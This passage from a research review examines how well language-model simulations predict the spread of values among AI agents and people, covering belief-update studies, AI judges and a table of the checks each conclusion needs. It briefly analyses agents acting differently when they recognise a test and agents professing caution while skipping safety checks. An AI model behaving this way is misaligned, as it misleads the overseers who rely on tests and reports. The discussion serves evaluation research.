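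The same problem could affect any simulation that assigns values through prompts, as CIVA did. Researchers can avoid it by measuring values before the first interaction, as Chang and colleagues did in their study of competitive games. Their results therefore don't depend on assuming that a prompt worked.

### Tests against human belief change

Two studies from 2026 compared language models directly with people who were changing their minds. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments on a topic and gave their view again. Six language models then simulated every participant, using their demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and actual starting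 view.

Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias, but all six made sizeable errors about individuals. On a five-point scale, the average error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. The models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of which comments were most convincing were almost unrelated to the participants' rankings.

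When the models also had to guess people's starting views, all six failed to reproduce either the starting or the final views. Demographic and personality details didn't consistently help. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which errors in one round become the starting point for the next. This is plausible, but they tested only one update at a time, so they didn't measure how errors accumulate.

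Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, used 12 models to simulate 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and then had a chance to revise their own. Ten models produced starting views that differed significantly from the human ones. Eleven moved towards their peers' average more consistently than people did, and the difference was significant for eight. However, the models were good at predicting which peers people would choose to follow.

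A benchmark of security and privacy behaviour has similar results, although its scores are hard to interpret. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns 15 studies of people into 30 tests. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models weren't reliably better. Some set-ups scored above 95 on tests of behaviour, but such scores probably indicate exaggerated effects more than a close match to people. On these tests, a simulation in which the experimental change has no effect scores 50, and larger effects score higher even if the effect in people was small. A score of 95 requires a behaviour to be about 63 times as common in one condition as in the other.

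These failures matter when a model of value spread includes people. In the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues studied, beliefs lock in when the number of people, multiplied by the weights that the AI and the people give each other, exceeds 1. Suppose there are 100 people, the AI gives them a weight of 0.1, and they give it a weight of 0.08. The product is 0.8, so errors fade. If a modeller replaces the people with more conformist language models that give the AI a weight of 0.12, the product is 1.2 and the simulation wrongly predicts lock-in.

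### When language models simulate language models

Simulated agents don't need to behave like people if the question is whether one company's coding agents will influence one another, because they can run on the same model as the deployed agents, with the same instructions. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) mentions concerns that language-model agents behave too much alike, but this can be an advantage when simulating a fleet of copies, which may really be that uniform.

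This reply is largely right about human likeness, but the simulated agents still have to resemble the deployed ones, as do their contacts, tasks, tools and supervision. Even exact copies of the deployed agents can give a wrong forecast if the simulated network is unrealistic.

Prompt wording is a serious problem for claims about language-model agents in general. It is less of a problem when an operator tests its own agents, because the operator can copy their system prompt exactly. Even then, a forecast may no longer hold after someone edits the prompt, given the 76-point effect of changing a paragraph to a list.

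Researchers often can't test the model that a company will deploy. Banerjee and Moghaddas used two small models, and Atif and colleagues used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Readers can't safely adjust old results by assuming that newer or larger models are more resistant, because more capable models were not always safer in the relay chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues.

Many of the simulations also used copies of a single model. That is a reasonable way to simulate one company's fleet of agents, but not an online market where agents from many companies interact. Laustsen and colleagues found that a model can respond quite differently to other models than to copies of itself.

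An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent adopts a value after 10% of messages in ordinary work but only 2% when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of all tests. The measured rate would be 6%. In the worked model, this would give a reproduction number of 0.72, so the company would expect the value to die out. In ordinary work, the number would be 1.2, high enough for the value to spread. Realistic tasks reduce the risk, but the company would also need to compare the test results with logs of ordinary work.

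### Whether the measurement captures a value

Even with the right model, a simulation can mislead if the researcher measures what agents say they value instead of what they do. Models' stated values can differ from their conduct, so agents could converge on statements about caution while continuing to skip safety checks. A better test would give each agent a new task in which caution takes extra time or loses points, and record what it does.

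Researchers often use an AI judge because there are too many transcripts for people to read. Atif and colleagues compared two AI judges with two human annotators on 40 conversations, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.41 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.10. They chose Gemini as the main judge, but it agreed much more with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35), so the difficulty is partly that people also disagree about which values a conversation expresses.

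Judging errors matter most when a value is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents hold a value, and the judge detects it in 90% of them but also wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. It will flag 18 holders and 49 non-holders, so nearly three quarters of the apparent cases are false. If the researcher knows both error rates, a correction is possible:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

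Correcting the judge's reported rate of 0.067 for its false positive rate of 0.05 and true positive rate of 0.90 gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct share of agents with the value. But the error rates can change during a run. If agents begin to copy one another's phrases, the judge may report the value more often even though no additional agent has acquired it.

Many experiments avoid judges by measuring something simpler, such as which letter an agent picks, how it writes or which animal it prefers. Researchers can use these proxies to measure transmission precisely and to identify mechanisms such as collective bias. It is less clear whether the results apply to values. An agent gives up little by switching words in the naming game, but a value can require it to give something up in every task, which might make the value much harder to spread.

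Researchers can test a proxy for an agent's value in two ways. First, the proxy should change when they change the value by a known method, such as fine-tuning, but not when they change only the agent's writing style. Second, it should predict what the agent does in unfamiliar tasks. A count of the word "careful" would probably fail the second test, because agents can start using the word without becoming more cautious.

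### Which checks each conclusion needs

Ye and colleagues ask for more testing of claims that explain a mechanism than of claims that only suggest a possibility, and for the most testing of claims that guide policy. The table applies this principle to the spread of values.

| Conclusion | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| A stated set of rules can make a value spread | Verified code and a full description of the model |
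| Language-model agents may spread a value in this way | The checks above, plus repeated runs with different prompt wordings and models |
| A particular mechanism causes the spread in a simulation | Runs without the mechanism, a sensitivity analysis and a measurement of values before the first interaction |
| That mechanism caused a recorded spread | A comparison with rival rules, and evidence that separates them, such as the effect of reducing contact |
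| One company's agents pass on a value | Tests with the deployed model and prompts, measurements of conduct in new tasks, and a comparison of any AI judge with human judges |
| AI agents will change people's values | Human data on starting beliefs and on how people revise them |
| A certain share of deployed agents will adopt a value | Rates measured in deployment, a range of results for any unknown rates, and successful forecasts of data not used to build the model |
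| A safeguard will prevent the spread | The checks for a forecast, plus a trial that assigns the safeguard at random to separate groups of agents |
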